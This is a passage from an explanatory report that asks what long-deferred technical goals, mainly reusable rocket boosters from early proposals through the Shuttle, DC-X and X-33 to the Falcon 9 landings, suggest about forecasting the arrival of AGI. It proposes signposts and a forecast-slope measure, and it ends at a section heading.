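# Long-deferred technical goals that were eventually met, and what their arrival suggests about AI

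## What counts as a long-deferred goal, an arrival and a signpost

A long-deferred technical goal is one that engineers and companies repeatedly promise in public and fail to deliver for decades, until most people doubt it will ever be met. One such goal was to land and reuse an orbital rocket's booster, the first stage that supplies the early thrust and then separates. Others were practical speech recognition, mass-market electric cars, machines that beat the best players at the board game Go, and driverless taxis. All five have since arrived, at least in part. Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, have also been passing for decades without its arrival, and people disagree about how much evidence those failed predictions provide.

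People often joke that a long-deferred technology is the technology of the future, and always will be. The joke is adapted from an older quip about Brazil, and a version about nuclear fusion was in print by 1990, according to Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*. Santilli's *Gallium arsenide vs silicon* quotes a 1997 biography of the computer designer Seymour Cray in which engineers tell the joke about gallium arsenide, the material Cray wanted for the circuits of a new machine. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi used to hear it about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use, as he points out in *Fusion power’s future* (2022). The joke is therefore no guide to which late technologies will stay late.

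The joke about fusion applies equally to AI. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, said that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Around the same time, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job by 1985. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems in science, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. A sceptic can argue from this record that the field's current predictions are probably wrong too.

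Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used a simple model to estimate how much we can conclude from the record of failure alone. The model treats each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. If you gave the first trial a 1 in N chance of success, then in the version Davidson favours, n years of failure lower the chance for the next year to 1 in (N + n). After 64 failures, someone who started at even odds is down to 1 in 66, while someone who started at 1 in 300, Davidson's central guess, has only moved to 1 in 364. The failures therefore tell people little if they never expected quick success. The result depends mostly on the starting guess, and Davidson calls the arguments for any particular guess fairly weak.

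By design, the model also leaves out everything an observer might know about how close the work is to its goal. Its inputs are the years, the researchers, the computing power and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. Signposts are an attempt to use some of the information it omits.

### The stages of arrival

"Arrival" can mean any of three stages, so an arrival date is unclear unless the stage is given. A goal reaches demonstration when the technology works in front of witnesses, paid use when customers outside the project pay for it, and ordinary use when large numbers of people rely on it and no longer find it remarkable. A failed attempt is an earlier effort that looked like arrival to many people at the time but did not lead to ordinary use, though it may have left behind useful parts and experience.

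The choice of stage can move an arrival date by decades. It is defensible to say that the driverless car arrived in 1987 or that it has not arrived yet. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself 20 kilometres on a public freeway while the people aboard kept their hands off the controls. Cars with nobody inside reached public roads only in late 2017, when Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, ran them near Phoenix. Waymo now sells rides, and by August 2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, calls that tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

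Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, thinks most bad predictions come from confusing stages like these. He estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. These are rules of thumb from one long career, but they are a reason not to treat a demonstration as evidence about ordinary use.

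The goal itself can also shift. A flying car was originally supposed to drive on roads as well as fly. Brooks complains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that companies now use the name mostly for electric aircraft that cannot move on the ground. Brooks has a similar complaint about driverless taxis, because remote staff can give Waymo's cars instructions when they get stuck. To score a forecast fairly, an observer has to write down the goal as people stated it at the time.

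### Brooks's rule

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a rule for judging how far off a technology is, in a post that also made dated predictions, including several about self-driving cars. The rule reappeared that November in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*. If nobody has shown an idea working even in the lab, it is a long way off, even if physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, it is still distant. If versions are already in use at scale and most of the remaining work is evolutionary refinement, it may come fairly soon. Even then, people may not want it or may not bother to adopt it. For example, engineers had fully defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996, and it faced no technical obstacles. By Brooks's own rules of thumb it should have been everywhere by about 2010, yet at the end of 2017 it carried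 between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on where one measured.

By this standard Brooks called electric cars and reusable rockets "fairly easy", meaning that their builders started with many problems already solved. Carmakers had a century of practice with brakes, steering, windows and wipers, and roads, insurance and licensing were already in place. Rocket engineers could build on the V-2's turbopumps and more than twenty later families of liquid-fuelled rockets. They also had earlier vertical landings to learn from, from a Rolls-Royce test rig in the 1950s to the lunar module in 1969. The grid fins that steer a returning Falcon booster go back to Soviet theory of the 1950s.

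Fusion, flying cars, self-driving cars and the hyperloop were on the "very hard" list for different reasons. Fusion needs magnetic fields that engineers had struggled for decades to generate and control. A flying car has to meet two conflicting sets of engineering demands. Self-driving cars had no real precedent, had to handle an open-ended range of odd situations, such as temporary road signs, and raised unsettled questions of law and liability. The hyperloop, which would send passenger capsules through a partly evacuated tube, required many separate inventions that then had to work together.

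The rule's reliability depends on the observer's idea of what counts as a "version". A self-driving car has brakes and wipers and runs on insured public roads, just as an electric car does, yet a century of carmaking counts only for the electric car. Brooks's reason, in effect, is that a battery and motor replace parts engineers understand, while nobody had ever replaced the driver. That seems right, but it means the observer must already know which part is hard, and two well-informed people could disagree about that.

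The judgment that reusable rockets were an easy goal also came late. SpaceX had already made five launches on used boosters by January 2018, according to Brooks's count, reprinted in *Rodney Brooks on the state of AI and Robotics* (2026). Calling the goal easy in 2018 explained a success well, but it was a much less risky claim than it would have been in 2008.

### Six candidate signposts

A signpost is something that an observer can see before arrival and that is more common before success than before failure. Excited press coverage doesn't qualify, because it comes before many failures as well as most successes.

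The idea has precedents in AI forecasting. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), proposed asking experts to map which milestones lead to which, to identify early warnings of transformative progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends tracking indicators, but warns against letting them trigger a response automatically. The same caution applies to the six indicators below, which are candidates until the histories support them.

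1. There is a working demonstration at full scale. The complete system has to have done the promised job, at the promised size, more than once, and in conditions its builders did not arrange. Laser fusion shows how a real achievement can fall short of this. The National Ignition Facility in California has ignited fusion fuel ten times, but its lasers fire one to three times a day and a power plant would need about ten shots a second, according to scientists in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. Since demonstration is already the first stage of arrival, this signpost can only point towards paid use and ordinary use.

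2. A measured trend is heading for a known usability threshold, the level of performance or price below which hardly anyone uses a technology and above which use spreads quickly. Can the observer name a number that people measure the same way each year, and write down beforehand the value at which customers would want the thing? It is easy to pick the wrong value. Fusion researchers celebrate when a reaction gives out more energy than went into the fuel. A power company needs the plant to come out ahead after the losses in all its equipment, which is a much higher bar.

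3. Another industry supplies the missing component. The way to check is to name the part that holds the goal back and look for an unrelated product that already sells in volume with that part inside. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, gives a list for robots: cameras and motion sensors from smartphones, motors and battery cells from electric scooters, and three-dollar processors from household appliances that outclass the main processors of robots fifteen years older.

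4. A new source of money survives missed dates. Nobody can apply this test on the day the money arrives. The observer has to wait for the first broken promise and see whether the backers pay again. Fusion long depended on governments, and one founder of a fusion company told Gizmodo that many colleagues who left during the lean years never came back. Private investors are now the largest funders in western countries, which meets half of the condition. The hyperloop had private investors too, and all the companies formed to commercialise it have shut down.

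5. Customers pay for a lesser version. They should be outsiders spending their own money, and they should keep coming back for something that does part of the job. This signpost can stand for a very long time with nothing behind it. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, yet in July 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, stairs and clutter included.

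6. Expert dates stop receding. This one needs some arithmetic.

### The slope of a forecast

The slope of a forecast is the change in the expected arrival year divided by the number of years between the two forecasts. If experts in 2000 expected a technology in 2030, and experts in 2010 expected it in 2040, the slope is 10 divided by 10, or 1. The goal is still 30 years away, as in the "always 30 years away" joke. A slope of 0 means the expected date held, and a slope below 0 means it moved earlier. A forecast is receding if its slope is about 1 or more. Project managers plot ordinary deadlines the same way, with the date of each report along the bottom and the promised date up the side. microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?* explains that a flat line there means on schedule and a rising one means delay.

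Values between 0 and 1 are easy to misread. If the slope s stays steady, each passing year shortens the expected wait by only (1 − s) years, so a goal that experts place Y years away would take Y / (1 − s) years. At a slope of 0.5, a goal placed twenty years away would take forty, and at a slope of 1 it would never arrive.

Fusion can go even higher. In sixty years of briefings Turchi heard that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on, which is a slope of 2. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to measure this from 45 publications. Their summary figures follow the curve they fitted for a first plant supplying the grid. Turned into calendar years, they look like this:

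| Year of forecast | Years away | Expected arrival | Slope since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | n/a |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is now false and that progress is accelerating. The slope supports the first claim better than the second. The expected date stopped moving later, but it was no earlier in 2022 than in 2012. The early rows are also weak evidence. Only one of the publications from before 2000 concerns a demonstration plant, so the slope of 1.9 depends heavily on a single text. Several of the 45 only repeat the joke, which the review counts as a forecast on the grounds that anyone who quotes a number probably shares the sentiment.

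A slope is therefore worth computing only when successive forecasts share the same goal, the same stage of arrival and, as far as possible, the same group of experts. Even then, it measures opinion, and Turchi suspects that predictions about a technology in its exploratory phase are based more on enthusiasm than on facts. If so, a falling slope may show only that enthusiasm has returned.

### What the choice of cases rules out

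This report covers reusable boosters, speech recognition, electric cars, Go and driverless taxis because those goals were met, so these cases cannot show how often deferred goals are met. Davidson acknowledges the same selection bias in a report for Open Philanthropy, which lists eleven successful technologies that took a median of 75 years. The successes here can still be compared with failed attempts at the same five goals, such as an electric car that its maker withdrew or a reusable rocket that its sponsor cancelled. A signpost that appeared before the success is worth little if it also appeared before the failures, however impressive it looked at the time, but if it was missing before the failures, that counts in its favour. This comparison is also biased, because anyone who lists signposts in 2026 already knows how the five cases turned out.

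## Reusable rockets before 2002: proposals, the Space Shuttle and cancelled successors

Until 2015, almost every rocket that put a satellite into orbit flew only once. Its booster fell into the sea or onto empty land, and the next customer paid for a new one. According to the National Research Council's *Reusable Booster System* (2012), single-use hardware made up about 70% of the cost of launching the US Air Force's rockets. By 1957, the aircraft maker Convair was already studying ways to reuse its Atlas booster, according to *Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (2015) by Ragab, Cheatwood and colleagues. The main technical obstacle was weight, because anything added to bring a rocket back reduces the payload it can carry.

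### How landing equipment reduces payload

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a little propellant, Δm, at speed v_e. Momentum has to balance, so the rocket gains a little speed, Δv, where m Δv = v_e Δm. The same puff of exhaust adds more speed as the tanks empty and m falls. Adding up all the puffs gives the rocket equation:

delta-v = v_e ln(m0/m1)

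Here delta-v is the total gain in speed, m0 is the mass at liftoff and m1 is the mass left when the propellant runs out. Because of the logarithm, doubling the delta-v squares the ratio of m0 to m1.

A rocket needs a delta-v of about 9,400 metres per second to reach low orbit, counting losses to gravity and air resistance. *Rocket Performance* (2024), a University of Maryland course lecture, gives averages for existing rockets. Hydrogen-burning stages have an exhaust speed of 4,273 metres per second, and their tanks, engines and other dry parts make up 7.5% of the starting mass. The ratio of starting mass to final mass for a single-stage rocket is then e^(9,400/4,273), or about 9, so a 100-tonne rocket would reach orbit with a mass of about 11 tonnes. Subtracting 7.5 tonnes of dry parts leaves about 3.5 tonnes for legs, a heat shield, landing fuel and any satellite. A typical single-stage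 kerosene rocket with the same starting mass would have to finish at only 5 tonnes, less than its dry parts weigh, so it could not reach orbit even without a payload.

*Cold Equations of Spaceflight* (2005), an opinion piece, is more pessimistic. It puts propellant at 92% of a single-stage hydrogen rocket's takeoff weight, which leaves 8% for everything else. The upper stages of the Saturn V, the Apollo programme's moon rocket, had a dry mass of about 10%, even without recovery gear.

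Dropping the empty first stage partway up makes the problem much easier. The University of Maryland's *ENAE 483/788D Lecture #02 (Rocket Performance) Problems* (2024) works through the two-stage Atlas V, which weighs 336 tonnes at liftoff and delivers 8.1 tonnes. Adding a kilogram to the upper stage reduces the payload by a kilogram, because both reach orbit, but adding it to the first stage reduces the payload by only 0.16 kilograms. The first stage carries the extra weight for only part of the climb, and when its fuel runs out the whole rocket still weighs 52 tonnes, so one kilogram barely changes the ratio in the equation. Holding back a kilogram of the first stage's fuel for landing reduces the payload slightly more, by about 0.19 kilograms, because the rocket also loses the push that fuel would have given.

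First stages are also slower when they separate. Ragab and colleagues put the speed of lower stages at 3 to 6 kilometres per second, compared with 7 to 8 for an upper stage in low orbit. The booster, which also contains the most valuable engines, is therefore the logical part to reuse first. But several of the best-known early projects tried to bring the whole vehicle back from orbit.

### The giant rockets of the 1960s

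Philip Bono, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, presented one of the most detailed of these designs in June 1963. NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, had paid for the study because it wanted a successor to the Saturn V (*ROMBUS*, 2025). Bono's rocket, also called ROMBUS, would have weighed about 6,350 tonnes at liftoff. Eight hydrogen tanks would have dropped off on the way up and parachuted into the Atlantic for a ship to collect. The central body would have returned engine first, using the engine as a heat shield cooled by liquid hydrogen flowing through it. Parachutes would have slowed it further, and at about 760 metres it would have dropped them, lit four combustion chambers and landed on four legs in Florida.

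Bono expected 76 days between launches and a cost of $5 to $12 per pound in orbit, depending on reliability. The cost estimates came without an explanation of how he had calculated them. NASA ended the study in March 1964, before anyone had built the engine or tried to re-enter behind it. The agency had already chosen the Saturn V for the Moon landing, and the White House soon made clear that it wanted the programme after Apollo to concentrate on Earth orbit, so such a large rocket had nothing to carry.

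Krafft Ehricke's Nexus, designed at General Dynamics in the same decade but never built, had the same problem on an even larger scale. The smaller of its two versions would have weighed 12,000 short tons, carried 1,000 short tons to orbit in a single stage, and landed in the ocean using parachutes and braking rockets.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle did fly, and its planners expected it to fly often. In mid-1970 Max Hunter of Lockheed proposed that 95 flights a year would cut the cost per flight to about $350,000, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a NASA history in the National Space Society's online edition. In the early 1970s NASA was talking about 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each, as the policy researcher Roger Pielke recalls in Michigan Public's *Shuttle Legacy Grand, Though Not What Was Planned* (2011).

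These flight rates were part of the argument for building the Shuttle. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, a study for NASA, assumed 514 to 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 43 to 52 a year. They found that the investment would pay for itself if the United States kept launching as often as its unmanned programme had in the 1960s. The largest saving they identified came from bringing satellites back to repair and reuse them, so their case depended on satellite owners changing how they worked, as well as on the Shuttle.

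Budget limits then changed the design. The plan in early 1971 was for two piloted, fully reusable stages, costing $12.8 billion including a space tug and launch sites. Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999) describes how the White House budget office proposed that May to hold NASA to $3.2 billion a year, and NASA responded by capping Shuttle spending at $1 billion a year. NASA settled for a reusable orbiter with a disposable fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters that it recovered from the sea. The Air Force and intelligence agencies had their own demands, including a large payload bay and big wings for a long glide home. Smithsonian magazine's *Launch. Recover. Repeat* blames these political compromises, more than any technical limit, for the result.

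Between 1981 and 2011 the Shuttle flew 135 times, or four to five times a year. Ragab and colleagues divide a total programme cost of $209 billion by those flights and get more than $1.5 billion each. That figure isn't comparable with the promised $15 million, because it includes development, while the $15 million was only the marginal cost of adding a flight. *Space Transportation* (1993), from the US Congress's auditors at GAO, allows a closer comparison. NASA then put the average cost of a flight at $413.5 million, excluding $30.2 billion of development, but estimated that cancelling one flight would save only $44.4 million. US consumer prices were by then about three and a half times their 1971 level. If the $15 million was in 1971 dollars, the marginal cost was roughly as promised, at least on NASA's narrow definition.

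The GAO figures also mean that cutting a flight left almost 90% of its average cost in place. Much of that cost was for people and facilities that NASA needed whether the Shuttle flew four times a year or eight. Refurbishing the orbiters took too long for NASA to spread the cost over 48 flights a year. After each mission, technicians inspected the heat-shield tiles one by one and removed the main engines for overhaul. The solid boosters came back soaked in salt water, so crews had to clean them, take them apart and rebuild them. Reuse saved hardware but required a large permanent workforce, and the slow turnaround meant that its wages were spread over few flights.

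From late 1982 NASA charged customers only a quarter to a half of what a Shuttle flight cost, according to Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*, and makers of conventional rockets had almost closed their assembly lines as a result. Because of these low prices, an observer in 1985 could have wrongly concluded from the order book that reuse had succeeded. In 1975 *Flight International* had reported that most American expendable rockets would be gone within a decade, and for a while that looked about right. The *Challenger* orbiter broke apart in January 1986. The Pentagon had already abandoned the Shuttle, and the expendable rockets that the Shuttle was meant to replace were still flying after its retirement in 2011.

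### DC-X and X-33

The next American attempts went back to a single stage. In 1989 Hunter helped persuade Vice President Dan Quayle that the military needed a rocket it could relaunch quickly, and the missile-defence agency paid McDonnell Douglas to build the DC-X, a one-third-scale test vehicle 12 metres tall. On 18 August 1993 in New Mexico, it rose 46 metres, hovered, moved sideways by about 107 metres and landed upright after 59 seconds, according to Amusing Planet's *DC-X* (2021).

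The DC-X and an improved version, the DC-XA, made twelve flights. The highest reached about 3,100 metres and lasted 142 seconds, and the team once flew the vehicle again after 26 hours. On 31 July 1996 a landing leg failed to extend, and the rocket tipped over and exploded. NASA, which had taken over the project, decided not to replace it, although a new one would have cost only about $50 million.

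These flights showed that a small crew could land a rocket on its engines and refuel it within about a day, but not that such a rocket could reach orbit. The DC-X weighed 18.9 tonnes full and 9.1 tonnes empty, so its empty mass was 48% of its liftoff mass. A single-stage orbital rocket has to keep its empty mass and payload together to around 10%. The DC-X also never flew fast enough to need substantial protection from the heat of re-entry.

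NASA put its money into the X-33 instead, a half-scale test vehicle for a single-stage spaceplane that Lockheed Martin planned to call VentureStar. The spaceplane was to take off vertically, land on a runway, last for 100 flights and be ready to fly again in seven days. The X-33 had a composite hydrogen tank to save weight. Its unusual engine did well on the test stand, with 14 planned firings and more than 1,460 seconds of running time by spring 2000. But the tank failed in a test that combined extreme cold with structural loads. NASA cancelled the project in 2001, when it had cost $1.33 billion and the X-33 had not yet flown.

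Both projects ended after one serious hardware loss. Richard Webb, who worked on the X-33, argues in *Is It Worth It?* (2016) that this was because governments and large public companies had jointly funded both vehicles, and such backers tolerate failure less than a private owner with plans beyond selling launches. Smithsonian magazine offers another explanation, that NASA compared each new design with optimistic plans for a better Shuttle, and only a single-stage rocket looked good enough on paper to compete. This would explain why the agency kept choosing the hardest version of the goal, even though many design studies had favoured two stages.

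### Too few satellites to launch

A reusable rocket costs a lot before it earns anything, so its owners need many flights to get their money back. Investors also value income less the later it arrives. At a required return of 20% a year, a dollar that arrives in eight years is worth 1/1.2^8, or about 23 cents, today. Assuming five years of development, five years of service and a price of $80 million per launch, Webb calculated that a new reusable rocket would need 15 to 18 flights a year in the best case, with only $500 million of development costs, and more than 100 in the worst. For comparison, the busiest rocket family in the world flew 17 times in 2015.

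In the 1990s private companies expected mobile-phone satellites to provide those flights. Several firms planned to put dozens of satellites each into low orbit, and each network would need regular replacements. Kistler Aerospace, founded in 1993, designed a two-stage rocket, the K-1, whose stages would both return under parachutes and land on airbags. It signed up the satellite maker Space Systems/Loral as a customer. But in August 1999 Iridium, the first of the big phone networks, went bankrupt nine months after opening for business. The industry lost its access to credit, and the expected launches never came. Kistler filed for bankruptcy in 2003 without having flown the K-1.

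Webb cites a 2005 study by Hertzfeld and colleagues, which found that a 10% price cut would bring only about 5% more launches of heavy satellites to high orbits, so the industry would earn less. Demand for launches to low orbit responded more strongly to price, but the study still did not forecast large numbers of new customers. On those figures, a reusable rocket could work perfectly and still lose money. The estimate applied to prices at the time, though, and nobody had data on how customers would respond to much lower ones.

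### The 2012 review of the Air Force's plan

By 2012 the Air Force had a more modest plan that followed the logic of the rocket equation, reusing only the first stage and throwing the upper stage away. After separating, the winged booster would turn around at an altitude of about 30 kilometres, fire one engine to cancel its forward speed and head home, then glide to a runway. The Air Force asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, to check the technology and the costs.

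The committee thought the idea could work in the long run, writing that reusability "remains an option" for cheaper and more flexible launches. But it said four technologies needed more work: a high-performance kerosene engine, the turn-around manoeuvre, sensors to check the booster's condition between flights, and adaptive flight controls. Nobody had demonstrated the manoeuvre, so the committee recommended flying several small test vehicles before committing large sums.

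The committee had more doubts about the costs. The Air Force's analysts predicted savings of up to 50% at eight to ten launches a year, with each booster flying 50 to 100 times. Their models drew mostly on throwaway rockets because there was little experience with reusable ones. They also assumed a workforce of 307 people, slightly fewer than the 325 who had launched the older Atlas rockets, even though reusable boosters, unlike the Atlas, would have to be inspected after each flight. The Air Force's rules also required a second, independent launch system, which would take some flights away from the booster.

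The biggest uncertainty was competition from SpaceX, which was advertising Falcon 9 launches for $54 million. When the committee added a commercial rocket at about that price to its comparison, the reusable booster never became cheaper. The committee concluded that the business case could not "be closed" and that large investments were premature. Seradata's *US National Research Council pours cold water on USAF reusable flyback booster* (2012) reported that the head of the European Space Agency had similar doubts that autumn, saying that new rockets would not fly often enough to make reuse pay.

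SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster three years later, in December 2015. The review's advice about the Air Force's project still seems sound, and it correctly identified new companies as the main reason to distrust the forecasts. It was less useful for predicting when reuse would arrive. It compared a reusable government rocket with a cheap expendable one, but left out the possibility that the cheap rocket would become reusable. The high-performance engine it ranked as the top risk also proved unnecessary, since the Falcon 9 landed with a simpler type.

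### The signposts each attempt showed

The table scores these attempts on the first five signposts. "Partly" means that the evidence was real but covered only some of the goal.

| Attempt | Full-scale demonstration | Trend towards a usability threshold | Missing part from another industry | Money after missed dates | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBUS and Nexus | No | No | No | No | No |
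| Space Shuttle | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly, at subsidised prices |
| DC-X | Partly, at one-third scale | No | No | No | No |
| X-33 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kistler K-1 | No | No | No | No | Orders, but no flights |
| Air Force booster | No | No | No | No | No |

The Shuttle is difficult to classify because it met one version of the goal but not another. It was a full-size vehicle that returned from orbit and flew again, so by the end of 1981 it had met the goal of reusing a spacecraft. But NASA had promised that reuse would make launches cheap, and the Shuttle did not achieve that. The economic case assumed 40 to 50 flights per year, a rate the Shuttle never came close to reaching.

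The Shuttle's history also weakens the case for the fourth signpost. Public funding continued for thirty years after the first promises failed, partly because the Shuttle supported a large workforce, the astronaut corps and the space station. Its backers would have kept funding it whether or not launches became cheaper. Lasting funding is better evidence when the funders lose out if the goal is missed.

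The sixth signpost would have misled an observer in 2012. The 1975 forecast implied that reusable vehicles would take over by 1985. In the National Research Council's cost comparison, the Air Force's booster would enter service in 2032. The expected date had therefore moved back 47 years between 1975 and 2012, a slope of about 1.3, just before the first landing. This slope breaks the rules for a fair one because the two dates concern different vehicles and come from different people. The 2032 date also depended on when the Air Force expected to retire its existing rockets, so it was a poor measure of how soon anyone could build a reusable one.

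## Landing and reflying the Falcon 9 booster

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, first sold the Falcon 9 as a throwaway rocket. It has two stages, and nine kerosene-burning Merlin engines power the first, called the booster. The rocket first flew in June 2010. Over the next five years, SpaceX kept selling launches and used the boosters to practise returning to Earth after they had finished their part of a customer's launch. On 21 December 2015 a booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral, and in March 2017 SpaceX launched a used booster for the first time.

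### The flight back

A booster's return takes about six minutes and has five steps.

1. The stages separate about two and a half minutes after liftoff, some 70 kilometres up. The booster is then moving at roughly 2 kilometres per second, which is slow for a first stage. The upper stage does more of the work, so the booster has less speed to lose.

2. Small gas jets turn the booster around, and three engines relight for the boostback burn, which sends it back towards the launch site. A booster that is going to land on a ship far out at sea can shorten this burn or skip it. That saves fuel, so SpaceX uses the ship for heavier payloads.

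3. As the air thickens, three engines fire again for the entry burn. Slowing down here reduces the heating and the force of the air, so the booster doesn't need the kind of heat shield that a spacecraft needs to return from orbit.

4. Four grid fins, which are metal lattices near the top of the booster, steer it through the atmosphere. By turning them, the booster can move sideways towards its target without spending fuel.

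5. For the landing burn, usually a single engine lights for the last time. It brings the booster to a stop and corrects any remaining sideways error, and four legs fold out just before touchdown.

Winds at high altitude regularly exceed 160 kilometres per hour. The SpaceX engineer Lars Blackmore explains in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that a missile is fast enough for these winds to have little effect and an aircraft can correct for them with its wings, but a falling booster has neither advantage. During its descent, the booster weighs about 35 tonnes, and the air slows it at up to six times the acceleration of gravity. It must land within about 10 metres of its target on a ship, or 30 metres on land, whereas Mars landers of the time had target areas kilometres across.

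### Why the booster must stop exactly at the ground

Even at its lowest setting, a single Merlin engine pushes up with more force than the weight of the nearly empty booster, so the booster can't hover. If the engine keeps running, the booster slows to a stop and then starts to climb again.

Suppose a booster is falling at a steady 200 metres per second and its engine pushes up with twice the booster's weight. Gravity cancels half of that push, so the booster slows by 9.8 metres per second every second. Ignoring air resistance and the fuel it burns, the booster needs 200²/(2 × 9.8), or about 2,040 metres, to stop. If the engine lights 50 metres too low, the booster hits the ground at 31 metres per second (over 110 kilometres per hour). If the engine lights 50 metres too high, the booster stops 50 metres above the ground. It then has to shut off its engine to come down, and it falls and hits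 the ground at the same 31 metres per second.

The computer can make some corrections during the landing burn because it can plan the burn at medium thrust and then throttle up or down. Hovering would waste propellant even if the engine allowed it, and the booster rarely carries enough for a second landing attempt.

### How the computer chooses a path

The booster also has to arrive over the right spot, upright and without sideways speed. Its computer looks for the thrust T, at each moment until touchdown, that uses the least fuel while obeying three conditions:

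- m × acceleration = T + m × g, where m is the booster's mass and g is gravity, pointing down
- Tmin ≤ |T| ≤ Tmax, where |T| is the strength of the thrust
- position and velocity are both zero at touchdown

According to Blackmore, engineers had solved the version of the landing problem with only vertical motion in the 1960s, but not the three-dimensional version. The engine's minimum thrust makes the three-dimensional version hard. Computers can solve an optimisation problem quickly and reliably if it is convex, which roughly means that the point halfway between any two permitted choices is also permitted. If no small change can improve a solution to a convex problem, no larger change can either, so the computer never gets stuck on a second-best answer. The landing problem isn't convex, because the engine may push to the left or equally hard to the right, but halfway between those is zero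 thrust, which is below the minimum.

In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, who were working on Mars landings, found a way around this. They added a variable that sets a ceiling on the thrust. The ceiling must lie between Tmin and Tmax, but the thrust only has to stay at or below the ceiling, and fuel use is calculated from the ceiling. With a change of variables to handle the shrinking mass, this version is convex. It allows thrusts that are too weak for the real engine, but Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that the path that uses the least fuel never includes one, essentially because there is no benefit in using fuel for thrust that isn't applied. The solution to the convex problem therefore also solves the original one. In 2010 Blackmore, Açıkmeşe and Daniel Scharf extended the method to cases where the lander can't reach its target and has to get as close as possible.

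Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense as Mars's, so the booster's computer can't ignore the force of the air as a Mars lander's can. Blackmore doesn't explain how SpaceX's software accounts for it. One published method handles conditions that don't fit the convex form by solving a series of convex approximations, each starting from the previous solution. Dragan and Botez used this method to model a Falcon 9 landing with limits on the thrust, the steering angle and how quickly the thrust can change.

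SpaceX generates its flight code with CVXGEN, a program that writes a very fast solver for one particular problem. The booster has only a fraction of a second to find a path. It crashes if the answer comes too late, and it may crash if the path wastes fuel.

The landing method is relevant to the third signpost, the arrival of a missing component from elsewhere. Research on planetary landings supplied the mathematics, and the slides for Açıkmeşe's 2024 lecture *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* list two NASA Mars landers alongside SpaceX's rockets as applications. The military developed GPS, which the booster uses to find its position. The DC-X team had neither the three-dimensional solution nor the computers to run it in flight.

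### Tests on launches that customers had paid for

SpaceX first tried parachutes, but the boosters broke up in the atmosphere before the parachutes could open. It then switched to using the engines to land.

| Date | Flight | What happened to the booster |
|---|---|---|
| June and December 2010 | First two Falcon 9 launches | Broke up before the parachutes opened |
| September 2012 to October 2013 | Grasshopper, a test vehicle in Texas | Made eight flights, up to 744 metres high, and landed each time |
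| 29 September 2013 | Canadian research satellite | Relit its engines, then spun and hit the sea hard |
| 18 April 2014 | NASA cargo | Touched down softly on the sea, which then destroyed it |
| 14 July 2014 | Orbcomm communications satellites | Touched down softly on the sea, tipped over and broke up |
| 10 January 2015 | NASA cargo | Reached the landing ship but crashed after its fins ran out of hydraulic fluid |
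| 14 April 2015 | NASA cargo | Reached the ship, tipped over and exploded |
| 28 June 2015 | NASA cargo | The rocket broke up on the way to orbit |
| 21 December 2015 | Orbcomm communications satellites | Landed on the ground at Cape Canaveral |
| 8 April 2016 | NASA cargo | Landed on a ship for the first time |
| 30 March 2017 | SES-10 communications satellite | The booster from April 2016 flew again and landed again |

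Customers had paid for every flight in the table except Grasshopper and the first launch in 2010. They wanted something in orbit, and what happened to the booster after separation didn't matter to them. SpaceX would have lost the booster anyway, so the only added costs of a landing attempt were the legs, fins, spare fuel and recovery crew. If the attempt failed, the engineers could try again on another launch a few months later. The DC-X and X-33 were only experiments, and their sponsors gave up after one serious loss.

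After the first reflight, Musk said that the development work had cost "probably at least a billion dollars" and that nobody else had paid for it, according to The Space Review's *Now to make it pay off* (2017). But SpaceX's business could survive failed landings. The owner of the SES-10 satellite had also seen the engineering details before it agreed to be the first customer on a used booster, and its technology chief denied that it was taking an inordinate risk.

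By January 2015 an observer could have seen most of this. Customers were already paying for an expendable version of the rocket, and full-size boosters had made soft touchdowns on the sea after real launches. An expert interviewed in DW's *Cheaper space rockets* after that month's crash thought SpaceX had only fine-tuning left and could succeed on the next attempt or the one after. The first landing on solid ground took eleven more months, partly because the June accident stopped all launches. Still, the forecast was much closer than one based on the history of reusable rockets would have been. Nobody could yet tell whether a landed booster would save any money.

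### Ten flights or two

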